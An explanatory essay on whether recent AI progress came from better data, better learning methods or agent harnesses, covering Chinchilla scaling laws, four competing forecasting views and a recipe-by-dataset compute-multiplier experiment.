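# Data efficiency and autonomous agents as sources of recent AI progress

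## How language models learn and how agents act

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given a passage, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A token is the unit of text the model reads and writes, roughly three quarters of an English word. Billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, determine these probabilities, and training adjusts them. In the years after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, people used language models mainly to write text and answer questions. By 2026 people were also giving them whole jobs, such as finding and fixing a bug in a program, and models were completing some jobs that take a skilled person hours.

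Researchers often give two explanations for recent AI progress. Models get more out of their training data than they used to, and they now work as agents, taking many actions in a row and reacting to the results. The two explanations are hard to separate because developers also train models to be agents, and because "getting more out of the data" can mean at least four different things.

### The stages of training

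Pretraining comes first and uses the most data. The developer collects trillions of tokens of web pages, books and computer code and runs the model on them. At each position the model predicts the next token, and an algorithm called the optimiser adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Error is measured by the loss, which is the average, over all positions, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A lower loss is better, and a loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% for the correct token. Pretraining can use so much text because nobody has to label it by hand.

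A pretrained model continues whatever text it receives, so it may well respond to a question with more questions. Developers change this by fine-tuning the model on demonstrations of the behaviour they want, such as a question with a good answer, or a bug report with the commands that fix it. People write these demonstrations, or stronger models generate them. The model learns to predict them token by token, as in pretraining but on a far smaller dataset.

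In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at a task. It makes several complete attempts, called rollouts, and a checker scores each one, for instance by running a program's tests. Training then updates the model's parameters to make the behaviour in the successful rollouts more likely. When the checker is a program rather than a person's opinion, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The developer then needs a reliable way to recognise a correct answer but doesn't have to supply one.

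Real pipelines have more steps than this. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists six for a fairly small open model: pretraining, a "mid-training" stage, an extension to longer documents, fine-tuning on examples, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. Developers can also train models specifically for agent work. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained a separate expert model for each of several fields, including mathematics, coding and agent tasks. It used fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning on each expert, then trained a single model to imitate them all.

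### The Chinchilla formula

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the hardware performs. A standard model requires roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. With a fixed amount of compute, a larger model must therefore train on fewer tokens. Until 2022, most developers favored larger models over more tokens. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

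Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested that habit. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. For example, many words could reasonably follow "she opened the". A/N^a is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^b is the penalty for training on a limited number of tokens. The constants A, B, a and b come from the fit, and the exponents a and b set how quickly the penalties shrink as N and D grow. A fitted formula that predicts loss from parameters and tokens in this way is called a scaling law.

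The constants in the original paper were off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from one of its charts, refitted the formula and got a clearly different answer. The original fitting software had stopped too early, as the original team confirmed. The corrected version is

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

The published constants imply that the best use of a budget is about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, which agrees with two other methods in the original paper. The corrected constants are still somewhat uncertain (the standard error on B alone is about 1,300). Researchers still routinely fit this form, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), a study of how such fits go wrong, calls the Chinchilla approach "widely used".

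Hoffmann and colleagues tested their prediction by training a new model, Chinchilla, with about the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the tokens (1.4 trillion). In the corrected formula, Gopher's penalty is about 0.05 for size and 0.13 for data, while Chinchilla's penalties are about 0.08 each, giving a smaller total. Chinchilla also scored higher on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, averaging 67.6% compared with Gopher's 60.0%. The returns from adding data diminish steeply. Doubling the data removes only about 22% of the data penalty, and halving that penalty takes between six and seven times as many tokens.

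Hardly any prominent developer now stops training at 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) compares the ratios of several well-known models, and *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) gives the ratios for more recent ones.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | about 1 |
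| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | about 1.7 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | about 1,900 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion active | 32 trillion | about 650 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, which means each token passes through only part of the network. The cost of running it therefore depends on its 49 billion active parameters rather than the full 1.6 trillion. This design favours somewhat more training tokens per active parameter, but Apte judges the observed ratios too high for the design alone to explain. Economics explains the rest, because a developer pays to train a model once but pays to run it on every token it serves, so a small model trained on far more tokens can be cheaper over its lifetime. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that training tokens per active parameter have grown 3.1 times a year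 since 2022 across models whose parameters anyone can download.

This is consistent with the 2022 result, which gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, because developers with millions of users have a different objective. However, recent models have trained on far more text for their size than the models of 2020, which complicates any simple claim that AI now learns from less data.

### Four meanings of "learning from less data"

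Interest in data efficiency (how little training data a system needs to reach a given level of performance) comes partly from a worry that training data will run short. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) starts from estimates that each year the stock of web text grows about 3% while the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold. However, people use the term "data efficiency" for largely unrelated improvements.

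**Fewer tokens for the same loss.** Here the learning procedure improves while the text stays the same. In the formula, the data penalty falls because B or b has changed. In his own experiment, Apte trained pairs of models on the same web text with the same architecture and settings, changing only the schedule of weight decay, which pulls the parameters slightly towards zero at every step. At the largest size, 932 million parameters, the new schedule reached the old schedule's best loss in 264,000 steps instead of 374,000. At about half a million tokens a step, that is 138 billion tokens instead of 196 billion, a saving of 30%. It is not known whether the saving would hold for models a thousand times larger.

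Most comparisons are harder to interpret. In *EMO* (2026), a baseline model trained on one trillion tokens beat an older model, OLMoE, trained on five trillion tokens of the same corpus. Better text can't explain that result, but the newer model also had several changes to its architecture and about twice as many total parameters, and larger models generally need fewer tokens to reach a given loss. Extra compute can also reduce the number of tokens needed. Kim and colleagues needed only about a fifth of the data at small scale, but their methods used much more compute. Needing fewer tokens therefore doesn't always mean needing less compute, and it doesn't prove that the algorithm is better.

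A developer can also keep the learning procedure the same and improve the training text by filtering out junk, changing the mixture of sources, or adding synthetic data (text that a model or a program has produced). Better text also changes the ratio of tokens to parameters discussed in the previous section. Besiroglu and colleagues point to work which found that the best ratio is lower when the text is better. Losses on different training texts are not a fair measure of these gains, because E depends on the text. A corpus full of repetitive boilerplate, for example, gives a low loss without producing a better model. A fair comparison needs a fixed set of held-out text or a set of tests that both models take. It also has to settle whether to count the effort of selecting good text, which people or other models do outside the training run.

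**Few examples in later training.** A pretrained model may need only a modest number of demonstrations to take on a new behaviour. The statistician and computer scientist Tatsunori Hashimoto argues in his lecture slides (Hashimoto, in *Back to the future*) that simple methods with the right data are effective for teaching models to follow instructions and, to a surprising extent, even to reason at length. The model builds on what it absorbed from trillions of tokens in pretraining rather than learning the skill from scratch, so those tokens are also part of the data behind the new behaviour. Consistent with this, van Duijn and colleagues report that fine-tuning results improve more when the developer starts from a larger pretrained model than when the developer collects more fine-tuning examples.

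In-context learning is a model's ability to adapt to new information in the current session without any change to its parameters. For example, a model given the manual for a programming library that did not exist when it was trained can often write working code with that library straight away. The manual is part of the text from which the model predicts. In an early measurement on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the Chinchilla model answered 16.6% correctly with no sample questions in front of it, 31.5% with five samples and 35.5% with 64. The samples did not supply the facts it was being asked for, so much of the first gain probably came from the model picking up what kind of answer was wanted. On a second set, TriviaQA, going from five samples to 64 brought no clear gain and in one version a small loss.

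A model loses what it learns this way when the session ends. Continual learning, in which a model makes lasting improvements from experience during use by changing its parameters, is a much harder problem. Models often use a document better when it is in their context than after training on it, and Hashimoto lists as an open question whether enough compute could close that gap completely.

The four can change independently. Apte's schedule does not show how well a model uses a manual, and a better filter for web pages does not make the optimiser any less wasteful.

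### The agent loop

An agent is a large language model (LLM) run in a loop, in which it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. The software around the model is called the harness. van Duijn and colleagues write "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness" and say that the harness builds the prompt, processes the model's answers, calls tools and keeps track of the state of the work.

Suppose a calendar program has a function that returns the number of days in February, and one of its tests fails. The harness assembles a prompt with an instruction to fix the fault and a list of tools for running commands, reading files and editing files. The model outputs only text, in this case a request to run the tests. The harness recognises the request, runs the tests and adds the result to the prompt, which now shows that the test expected 29 days for 2024 and got 28. Then it calls the model again.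 The model requests the file, and the harness adds its contents to the prompt, including code that doesn't account for leap years. The model writes an edit that adds a day whenever the year is divisible by four, the harness saves it, and the model requests another run of the tests.

The 2024 test passes, but a test for the year 1900 now fails, because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. With that failure in the prompt, the model writes a second edit containing the full rule, and the tests pass. The model then outputs a closing message with no tool request, so the harness ends the loop.

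The model chose each next step, and the harness carried it out and returned the result. The correction partway through relied on in-context learning, which did not change the model's parameters. The same agent could therefore make the same first mistake on a similar fault the next day, unless the harness had saved a note and put it in the new prompt. Longer tasks require more steps to go right or be repaired, which is one reason researchers describe agents by their time horizon. This is the length of task that an agent completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

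Developers can improve an agent's model or its harness without changing the other. *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026) measures how well AI research agents improve a given agent system when they may change its training data, training method or harness. One research agent, Kimi-K3, raised the system's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, from 32.9% to 38.0% by editing only the harness. When it was free to change anything, it left the harness unchanged and reached 51.7%. Harness edits alone brought no improvement on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. These results come from one research agent working on one starting system, so they cannot settle how much harnesses matter in general, but they do show that an agent's score depends on both its model and its harness.

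Tool-using agents of this kind developed between 2022 and 2024. In late 2022, Shunyu Yao and colleagues published ReAct, a method of prompting a model to alternate written reasoning with actions such as looking something up. In early 2023, researchers at Meta trained a model, Toolformer, to call tools such as a calculator while generating text. That spring, an open-source program called AutoGPT drew wide attention by running GPT-4 in a loop on open-ended goals, though it often got stuck. OpenAI added a standard format for tool requests to its programming interface in mid-2023. By the end of 2024, several groups had built agents to repair software, and Anthropic had released a model that could operate a computer using screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard.

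Agents in 2026 can repair faults that agents in 2023 could not. A successful repair does not show how much of this improvement came from an optimiser that extracted more from each token, better training text, more practice on similar faults, a harness that supplied the right file at the right moment, or more compute.

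## Four views of what drove the gains and what comes next

Any of these causes could have produced most of the improvement. Researchers disagree about which one did, so their forecasts differ. If the gains came from expert examples that developers bought, they will continue only where developers can buy more. If models have become better at learning, progress could spread to tasks that developers did not train them for.

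Most published opinion falls near one of four positions. Holders of the scaling view think that enough training on enough checkable tasks will produce general agents, and that inefficient training hardly matters. Holders of the data view think the gains came from more and better data, so models will stay weak wherever such data is hard to make. Holders of what could be called the compute-for-data view think models look like poor learners mainly because people compare them unfairly with humans and because text was easy to get. They also think known methods can reduce the data needed by using more compute. Holders of the new-method view think a person or an AI system will find a much better way of learning. The positions overlap, and several people hold parts of more than one.

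### The scaling view: enough practice produces general agents

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has believed since 2017 that progress depends far more on scale than on clever techniques. He described this view that year in "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" and restated it in February 2026 in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He says only about seven things matter much: the amount of compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that keeps working as training grows, and two ways of keeping a large training run numerically stable. Such objectives include predicting the next token and reaching a goal that a program can check.

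Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is now repeating the history of pretraining. Companies have published results in which a model's score on mathematics contests rises by about the same amount each time they multiply the length of training by a fixed factor. He says Anthropic sees this on a wide variety of tasks. As Patel had just remarked, though, no scaling law for reinforcement learning was publicly known.

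Amodei clearly thinks data matters, since it takes up two of the seven places on his list, but he denies that developers have to supply every skill separately. Patel pressed him on why companies now build practice tasks for Slack and other everyday software if models can learn such things on the fly. Amodei answered with the history of pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of literary text and transferred poorly to other kinds of writing. GPT-2 learned from a broad range of web pages, and abilities that nobody had targeted began to appear. Given a list of house sizes and prices, for example, it would continue the pattern and so perform a rough linear regression. Reinforcement learning started with mathematics contests, moved on to code and is now spreading to many other tasks, and Amodei expects this breadth to help models generalise as it did in pretraining.

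Amodei grants that it is puzzling that models need trillions of tokens when people manage with far fewer, but guesses that it "probably doesn't matter". He places pretraining somewhere between evolution and a human childhood because a network, unlike a brain, starts from random parameters. Once trained, he says, models are very good at learning within a session, where they can have a million tokens of context that would take a person days or weeks to read. He adds that coding agents already do well without learning on the job. Patel objects that programming is a special case, since the codebase works as a written memory that few other jobs may have. Amodei answers that this supports his point, because a new programmer might need six months to understand a company's code, while a model does the same learning by reading the code into its context.

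Amodei regards the obstacles to much longer contexts as engineering problems. He also thinks developers have a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two, but that they can get most of the way without it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, by contrast, called continual learning "the key" in a 2026 podcast that The Transcript Desk published as *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, and added that OpenAI was building it.

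Amodei forecasts a "country of geniuses in a data center", a large population of AI systems that match Nobel Prize winners intellectually and can do any digital work. He puts 90% on this happening within ten years and has a hunch, at about even odds, that it will take one to three. His remaining doubt is about work whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He is almost certain that AI will succeed there too because, he says, skills already carry over substantially from tasks that are easy to check to ones that aren't.

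Anthropic applies the same reasoning to AI research in *When AI builds itself* (2026). The company reports that the length of tasks that models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months. It calculates that if this continues, models could reliably complete tasks that take a person weeks in 2027. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design behind current frontier language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, and agents are already good at this work.

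The models' weak point is judging what to work on, and Anthropic concedes that it is unclear whether today's methods can fix this. The company has some early evidence of improvement. Its staff took 129 moments when a researcher had gone on a detour, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the human's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic notes that the comparison favours the models because it includes only moments where the human could have done better.

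OpenAI has a similar programme and says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By its own measurements, it already has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) traces his confidence to results from mid-2023, which persuaded him that OpenAI could scale up the training of models that reason. He strongly expects that the recent speed of progress could last into recursive self-improvement, when AI systems build their own successors.

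### Why wasteful training may not matter

People who hold the scaling view generally accept that training is wasteful. Their defence is economic, and Patel (2026), in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, sets it out for them, though he doubts their larger bet. A person's training serves one career. A developer trains a model once and can then run as many copies as its hardware allows, so the cost of learning spreads over every session. If training costs T, a session costs c to run and the model serves n sessions, the average cost of a session is

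T/n + c

Suppose a developer spends $2 billion on training a model that serves 10 billion sessions. Spreading that one-time cost over the sessions, which economists call amortisation, adds 20 cents to each. A method that taught the same skills for a tenth of the money would save 18 cents per session, too little to change which jobs are worth automating.

*The data black hole at the center of AI* (Patel, 2026) compares a model to a person who had to read every public repository on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, before becoming a competent developer. Nobody would pay for that education, because the graduate could work on only one project at a time. A model can do the same reading in one enormous training run and then work on many projects at once. On this argument, what matters to users is how quickly the finished model learns within their session, and Patel agrees that this has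 been improving with more reinforcement learning.

The same calculation applies to each separate skill, but n can be small for a single skill. Suppose the expert examples and practice software for one kind of task cost $1 million. Spread over ten million sessions, that is 10 cents each, but over a thousand sessions it is $1,000 each. Amortisation therefore works best for common tasks. Patel describes the laboratories' plan for office work as a bet that the common tasks of a software engineer, an analyst or an accountant really are common. For the scaling view to work for rare tasks, either skills must carry over from other training or the model must learn quickly within the session. Amodei expects both.

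### The data view: developers bought the gains

Forecasters usually split AI progress into compute and "algorithmic progress", which covers everything compute does not explain. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that data is a third factor and accounts for a large part of this leftover category. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) counts better data as part of "algorithmic progress" but admits that the name is probably a misnomer.

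Millidge, an AI researcher, argues from experience and says he presents no detailed evidence. His main example compares two open models, Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 and Alibaba's Qwen3 from 2025. They have practically the same architecture and training set-up, yet Qwen3 performs far better. He thinks a developer training on Llama 2's kind of data would need many orders of magnitude more compute to match Qwen3. Qwen3's dataset was larger, but he considers its content more important, which included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions close to what benchmarks measure.

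He compares this to the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores over the twentieth century, which many psychologists attribute partly to schooling and familiarity with test-like problems. A child whose parents have prepared them for an exam since birth will outscore an equally gifted child with no schooling, even if neither has seen the exact questions. Llama 2 probably retains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008 than Qwen3 does, but nobody tests for that, and Millidge agrees that nobody should.

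Patel considers reinforcement learning a way of making data, even though agents learn from their own attempts. In his account, the developer uses compute to find successful rollouts, then trains the model to predict them much as it would predict web text. This works only if the model already succeeds occasionally, because otherwise there are no successful rollouts to train on. To get a model to that point, developers pay experts for worked examples. Patel points to job listings from the data companies Mercor and Surge for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, write realistic securities filings or prepare market research templates. He estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts.

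Millidge also points to the practice copies of websites such as Amazon and Airbnb that developers commission for training agents. He compares the whole effort to the expert systems of the 1980s, when companies paid specialists to help turn their knowledge into hand-written rules. He put the annual revenue of Scale AI and Surge, two of the largest data suppliers, at around $1 billion each in 2025, most of it apparently from the big AI laboratories.

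As further evidence, Patel points to how quickly weaker developers catch up. He cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. A rival can train on a public model's answers, a practice called distillation, but it can't see the model's architecture or training settings. Patel reasons that catching up would be harder if those secrets drove most of the progress.

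Millidge also proposed a direct test: train model designs from 2022 and 2025 on datasets from both years and see where the gains come from. Patel and Han later ran a similar experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, comparing changes in models with changes in datasets since 2019.

If developers achieved the gains this way, models will be good at tasks that somebody has made data for and unreliable at others. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026) reports two versions of this worry. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, points out that much of the data needed to automate AI research does not exist yet, because it would have to come from people's unspoken know-how or from studies that nobody has run. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, Reed would expect months of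 recording before training could begin, a failed first round, and more time to learn how to use such data.

Peter McIntyre describes the shortage as a supplier. His company, Trajectory Labs, builds training environments for several leading developers, including tasks that teach models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Designing these tasks requires people who are very good at breaking into AI systems, and few are available to hire. He warns that rushing the work just produces "slop".

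Patel expects the slowest progress in work that a model cannot practise repeatedly under identical conditions, such as building a business. Still, the laboratories' revenue suggests to him that adding common tasks to the training data is enormously valuable commercially, even if models learn them inefficiently. Millidge's expected date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) moved somewhat later because so much human effort was needed. AGI here means a system that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. He also noted in 2025 that true algorithmic improvements were starting to contribute more than they had between 2022 and 2024, so he did not treat the pattern as permanent.

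### The compute-for-data view: models can learn from less, at a price

Samuel Knoche (2026), in *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, notes, as Patel does, that models train on vastly more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. Knoche thinks most of the difference has ordinary causes, one of which is unfair comparison. A teenager learning to drive already has nearly two decades of experience of the physical world, while many of the networks in such comparisons start from random parameters. A frontier model looks like a much faster learner after pretraining, when it can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from a single example.

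Price is another, because internet text was abundant and developers usually got a better model for their money by adding fresh text than by extracting more from each page. This was true even though repeating a dataset up to four times works almost as well as having four times as much text. Knoche infers that developers never tried very hard to save data and that several easy ways of doing so are still available.

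His examples include Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining, which Yang and colleagues published in 2025. The method finds pairs of related documents in a dataset, trains a model to write one from the other, and then uses that model to produce extra documents for pretraining. With models of 3 and 6 billion parameters, it recovered up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much unique text would have brought. Finding the pairs, training the writing model and generating the documents all take extra compute. Kim and colleagues' methods also use more compute to get more from limited data.

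For agents, Knoche puts most hope in model-based reinforcement learning, in which the system learns a world model that predicts what will happen after each possible action, then practises inside that model. A few real attempts can therefore support a lot of practice. RLVR as developers now use it has no world model, so the language model learns only from attempts it has actually made. Knoche's best example is Dreamer 4, a system that learned a simulation of the video game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play and then practised entirely inside the simulation. Obtaining diamonds in Minecraft takes thousands of decisions in a row, and Dreamer 4 was the first agent to do it without interacting with the real game during training. It also clearly outperformed earlier agents that had used 100 times as much data.

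Nobody has yet built a world model broad enough to cover everything language models do. Developers have also had little reason to build one for programming, because running code takes fewer resources than using a world model to predict its result.

Knoche doubts that a far better learning rule remains to be found. For years, researchers have proposed new optimisers that each beat the standard one, Adam, on some narrow test, but frontier developers still use Adam widely more than a decade after its invention. Newer optimisers such as Muon bring real gains, but these are far smaller than the gap between models and people. He accepts that a few recent methods save both data and compute, but expects that as developers exhaust these methods, saving data will increasingly require extra compute.

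He therefore expects neither a low-compute route to AGI nor a halt in progress. He thinks training an AGI would take at least a thousand times the compute that the best consumer graphics card could supply, so control over large data centres would remain a meaningful way to govern AI. Progress would be uneven, and superhuman programmers might arrive well before agents with lasting memories of their own experience. He also makes the amortisation argument that models could stay a hundred times less data-efficient than people indefinitely and still automate jobs quickly, because a second copy of a trained model needs only the compute to run it. Elsewhere, Knoche agrees with Amodei that fairly powerful systems, probably able to automate much office work, don't strictly need continual learning, though Knoche suspects continual learning isn't far off.

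### The new-method view: a much better way to learn exists

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes disputes Knoche's conclusion in comments on the essay. Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare a teenager's thirty hours of driving practice with the training data of a self-driving car company. He proposes instead giving a general-purpose algorithm the equivalent of 18 years to explore virtual worlds, watch videos and read books, followed by thirty hours in a car. If any known algorithm could learn to drive that way, he argues, somebody would have done it, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have been doing. He concludes that the brain can do something no current algorithm can, even with the same data. Knoche replies that size may be part of the obstacle, since a big enough network would not fit in a car's computer. He estimates a 60% or so chance that a much larger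 version of an existing model-based system could learn to drive as well as a person from roughly two years of driving experience.

Byrnes doesn't believe that brains are just enormous language models, though he considers the story coherent. Brains keep learning throughout life, and they plan with a model of the world. In his account, they do not learn by pure imitation, as language models do in pretraining, and the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a Transformer. He guesses that human-level AI will eventually need something like one consumer gaming graphics card, even for training from scratch. He bases this mainly on his estimate of how much computation the brain performs, and only secondarily on data efficiency.

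Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes a system that learns to predict in abstract terms how the world will change, and uses those predictions to plan. This has a lot in common with the world models Knoche recommends, but Knoche sees them as an addition to current systems, while LeCun wants to build on them rather than on current systems.

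The pseudonymous writer Gwern takes a position between Knoche and Byrnes. In *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting*, he suggests that brains are extremely large networks that train with very big, noisy updates. Such a network would perform badly until late in its training and memorise little, but could end up with solutions that generalise widely, saving data and compute. Gwern's explanation relies partly on size, as Knoche's does, and partly on a different way of training.

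People who agree that a method is missing can still disagree about when AGI will arrive. Knoche contrasts Byrnes with Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, who concludes that AGI is not close because nobody knows how to fill that gap.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) gives a reason to expect the discovery soon. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, expects ordinary scaling to continue until AI systems match human AI researchers. Those systems would then improve AI software very quickly inside a data centre and, in the process, develop a learning method at least as data-efficient as a person's. Human learning is the evidence that such a method is possible. Forethought names four routes to it: better algorithms for training from scratch, much better in-context learning, synthetic data,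 and entirely new paradigms. It is unsure about the first because it cannot tell how much the data efficiency of language-model training has improved.

The argument depends on distinguishing a trained network from the method that trained it. A network trained on chess plays Go badly. But AlphaZero, the method DeepMind used to train a chess network, also produced a strong Go player when it was used to train a new network on Go. Researchers developed the Transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved for life on the savanna, and people now use it to study string theory. Forethought therefore expects a method developed on digital tasks to work on most jobs, even if the first network it produced does not. The automated researchers could develop a method on some digital tasks, check whether it also works on very different ones, and revise it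 until it does.

A data-efficient method would make the shortage of recorded work much less serious. In four months, 1,000 people in one occupation could record about 300 years of experience. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the burst of software progress, and that data shortages would delay the burst but not stop it. Reed disagrees about the crucial step, and told Transformer that even a very good automated researcher would probably struggle to invent new paradigms.

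Forethought's forecast also draws on rival views. It assumes that the scaling view will hold long enough for AI research to be automated, and Forethought considers it quite plausible that better data explains a large fraction of the efficiency gains that people call algorithmic. Byrnes needs neither assumption because he bases his argument on the brain.

### Where the views part

Proponents of the four views disagree about why pretraining is inefficient, whether that matters, and who or what will fix it, but none of them claims that it is efficient. Few have made a forecast on every point, so some entries below follow from their reasoning rather than a stated prediction.

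| Point of dispute | Scaling view | Data view | Compute-for-data view | New-method view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did models become better learners, or did the data improve? | Scale did most of the work, with broad data as one ingredient; clever techniques mattered little | Mostly the data, which developers aimed at the skills they wanted | Learning methods improved somewhat, but cheap text gave developers little reason to save data | Better data may explain much of the gain; no current method learns as well as a brain |
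| Can compute make up for scarce data? | Yes, more training overwhelms most inefficiencies | Only where a checker can sort good attempts from bad ones | Yes, and most further savings of data will cost compute | A better method could save both |
| Why do people learn from far less? | Evolution did part of the work; the puzzle probably doesn't matter | Models lack something central to human learning | Prior experience, larger brains and practice in imagination | The brain uses a better learning method |
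| What does trial and error on tasks achieve, and at what cost? | Steady gains as training grows, for a cost the developer pays once | It makes new data, but each skill also needs many experts | Useful but wasteful until models can also practise inside a world model | Enough to automate AI research (Forethought); not enough for AGI (Byrnes) |
| Does skill carry over to new work? | Yes, once the practice is broad enough, including to much work that is hard to check | Weakly, so skill stays patchy | Often, where pretraining has given the model good foundations | Trained networks carry over poorly; learning methods carry over well |
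| How long a task will agents complete? | Tasks that take a person weeks, possibly in 2027 | Long tasks where developers can build repeatable practice, shorter ones elsewhere | Long programming tasks well before work that needs lasting memory | Long tasks in AI research first, then most jobs (Forethought) |
| What could slow or speed progress? | Chips, energy or missing research judgement could slow it; automated research could speed it | Scarce experts and data that nobody has recorded could slow it | The supply of compute sets the pace | Finding the new method would speed everything; nobody knows when that will happen |

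## Did models become better learners, or did the data improve?

Better datasets and better training methods both let developers reach a given level of performance with less compute, so researchers can compare the two by how much compute each saves. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that training an image classifier to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019.

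### How to measure a compute multiplier

Researchers call the saving a compute multiplier. To measure it, they train models with the old and new methods at several compute budgets and record the scores. They then pick a score and divide the compute the old method needed to reach it by the least compute the new method needed. If the old method scores 50 points with 10^19 FLOP and the new one reaches the same score with 2.5 × 10^18 FLOP, the multiplier is 4.

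*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) writes the multiplier as a function f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. Because f can change with C, a multiplier measured on small models may be wrong for large ones. The multiplier also measures savings in operations rather than tokens, so a method that halves the compute while doubling the training text still has a multiplier of 2. A reduction in compute therefore doesn't prove that models learn from less data.

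### Seven recipes crossed with seven datasets

Patel and Han's September 2026 experiment is the most direct attempt so far to separate the two causes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public dataset and one openly published model recipe (the architecture, optimiser, starting values and learning-rate schedule). The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the datasets from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText has only about 9 billion tokens, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb draws on scrapes of the whole web and uses much more sophisticated filtering.

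They trained new models on combinations of these at five compute budgets, from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. At each budget they varied the number of parameters to find the best balance between model size and the amount of training text. Every run used a context of 2,048 tokens and GPT-2's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Since losses on different datasets aren't comparable, they scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks.

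| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Multiplier per year | Multiplier over six years |
|---|---|---|
| New recipe | 1.24 | 3.7 |
| New dataset | 1.51 | 12.0 |
| Both | 1.57 | about 15 |

If the two gains were independent, we would expect their joint gain to be about 44 (12.0 × 3.7), but the last row gives only about 15 (1.57 to the sixth power). Noise is unlikely to explain a gap this large, because even the low ends of the error ranges for the single gains multiply to about 26, while the high end for the joint gain is about 20.

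Patel and Han nevertheless describe the gains as mostly independent, because they tested independence in points on the test rather than in compute. Across all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP, the sum of a recipe effect and a dataset effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. This implies independence in compute only if each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points everywhere.

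The score gains from a new dataset and a new recipe can add up even when their compute multipliers don't multiply. Suppose, as a made-up example, that going from 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP adds 12 points and going from 10^18 to 10^19 adds only 6. At any budget, the new dataset adds 6 points, the new recipe adds 3, and together they add 9. With the new dataset alone, a developer needs only 10^18 FLOP to match the old combination's score at 10^19, a multiplier of 10. The new recipe alone has a multiplier of about 3.2. With both, the developer can give up the 6 points between 10^19 and 10^18 FLOP plus 3 more. Those 3 points cover only a quarter of the next tenfold cut in compute, because the curve is steeper there. The joint multiplier is therefore about 18, while the product of the separate multipliers is 32.

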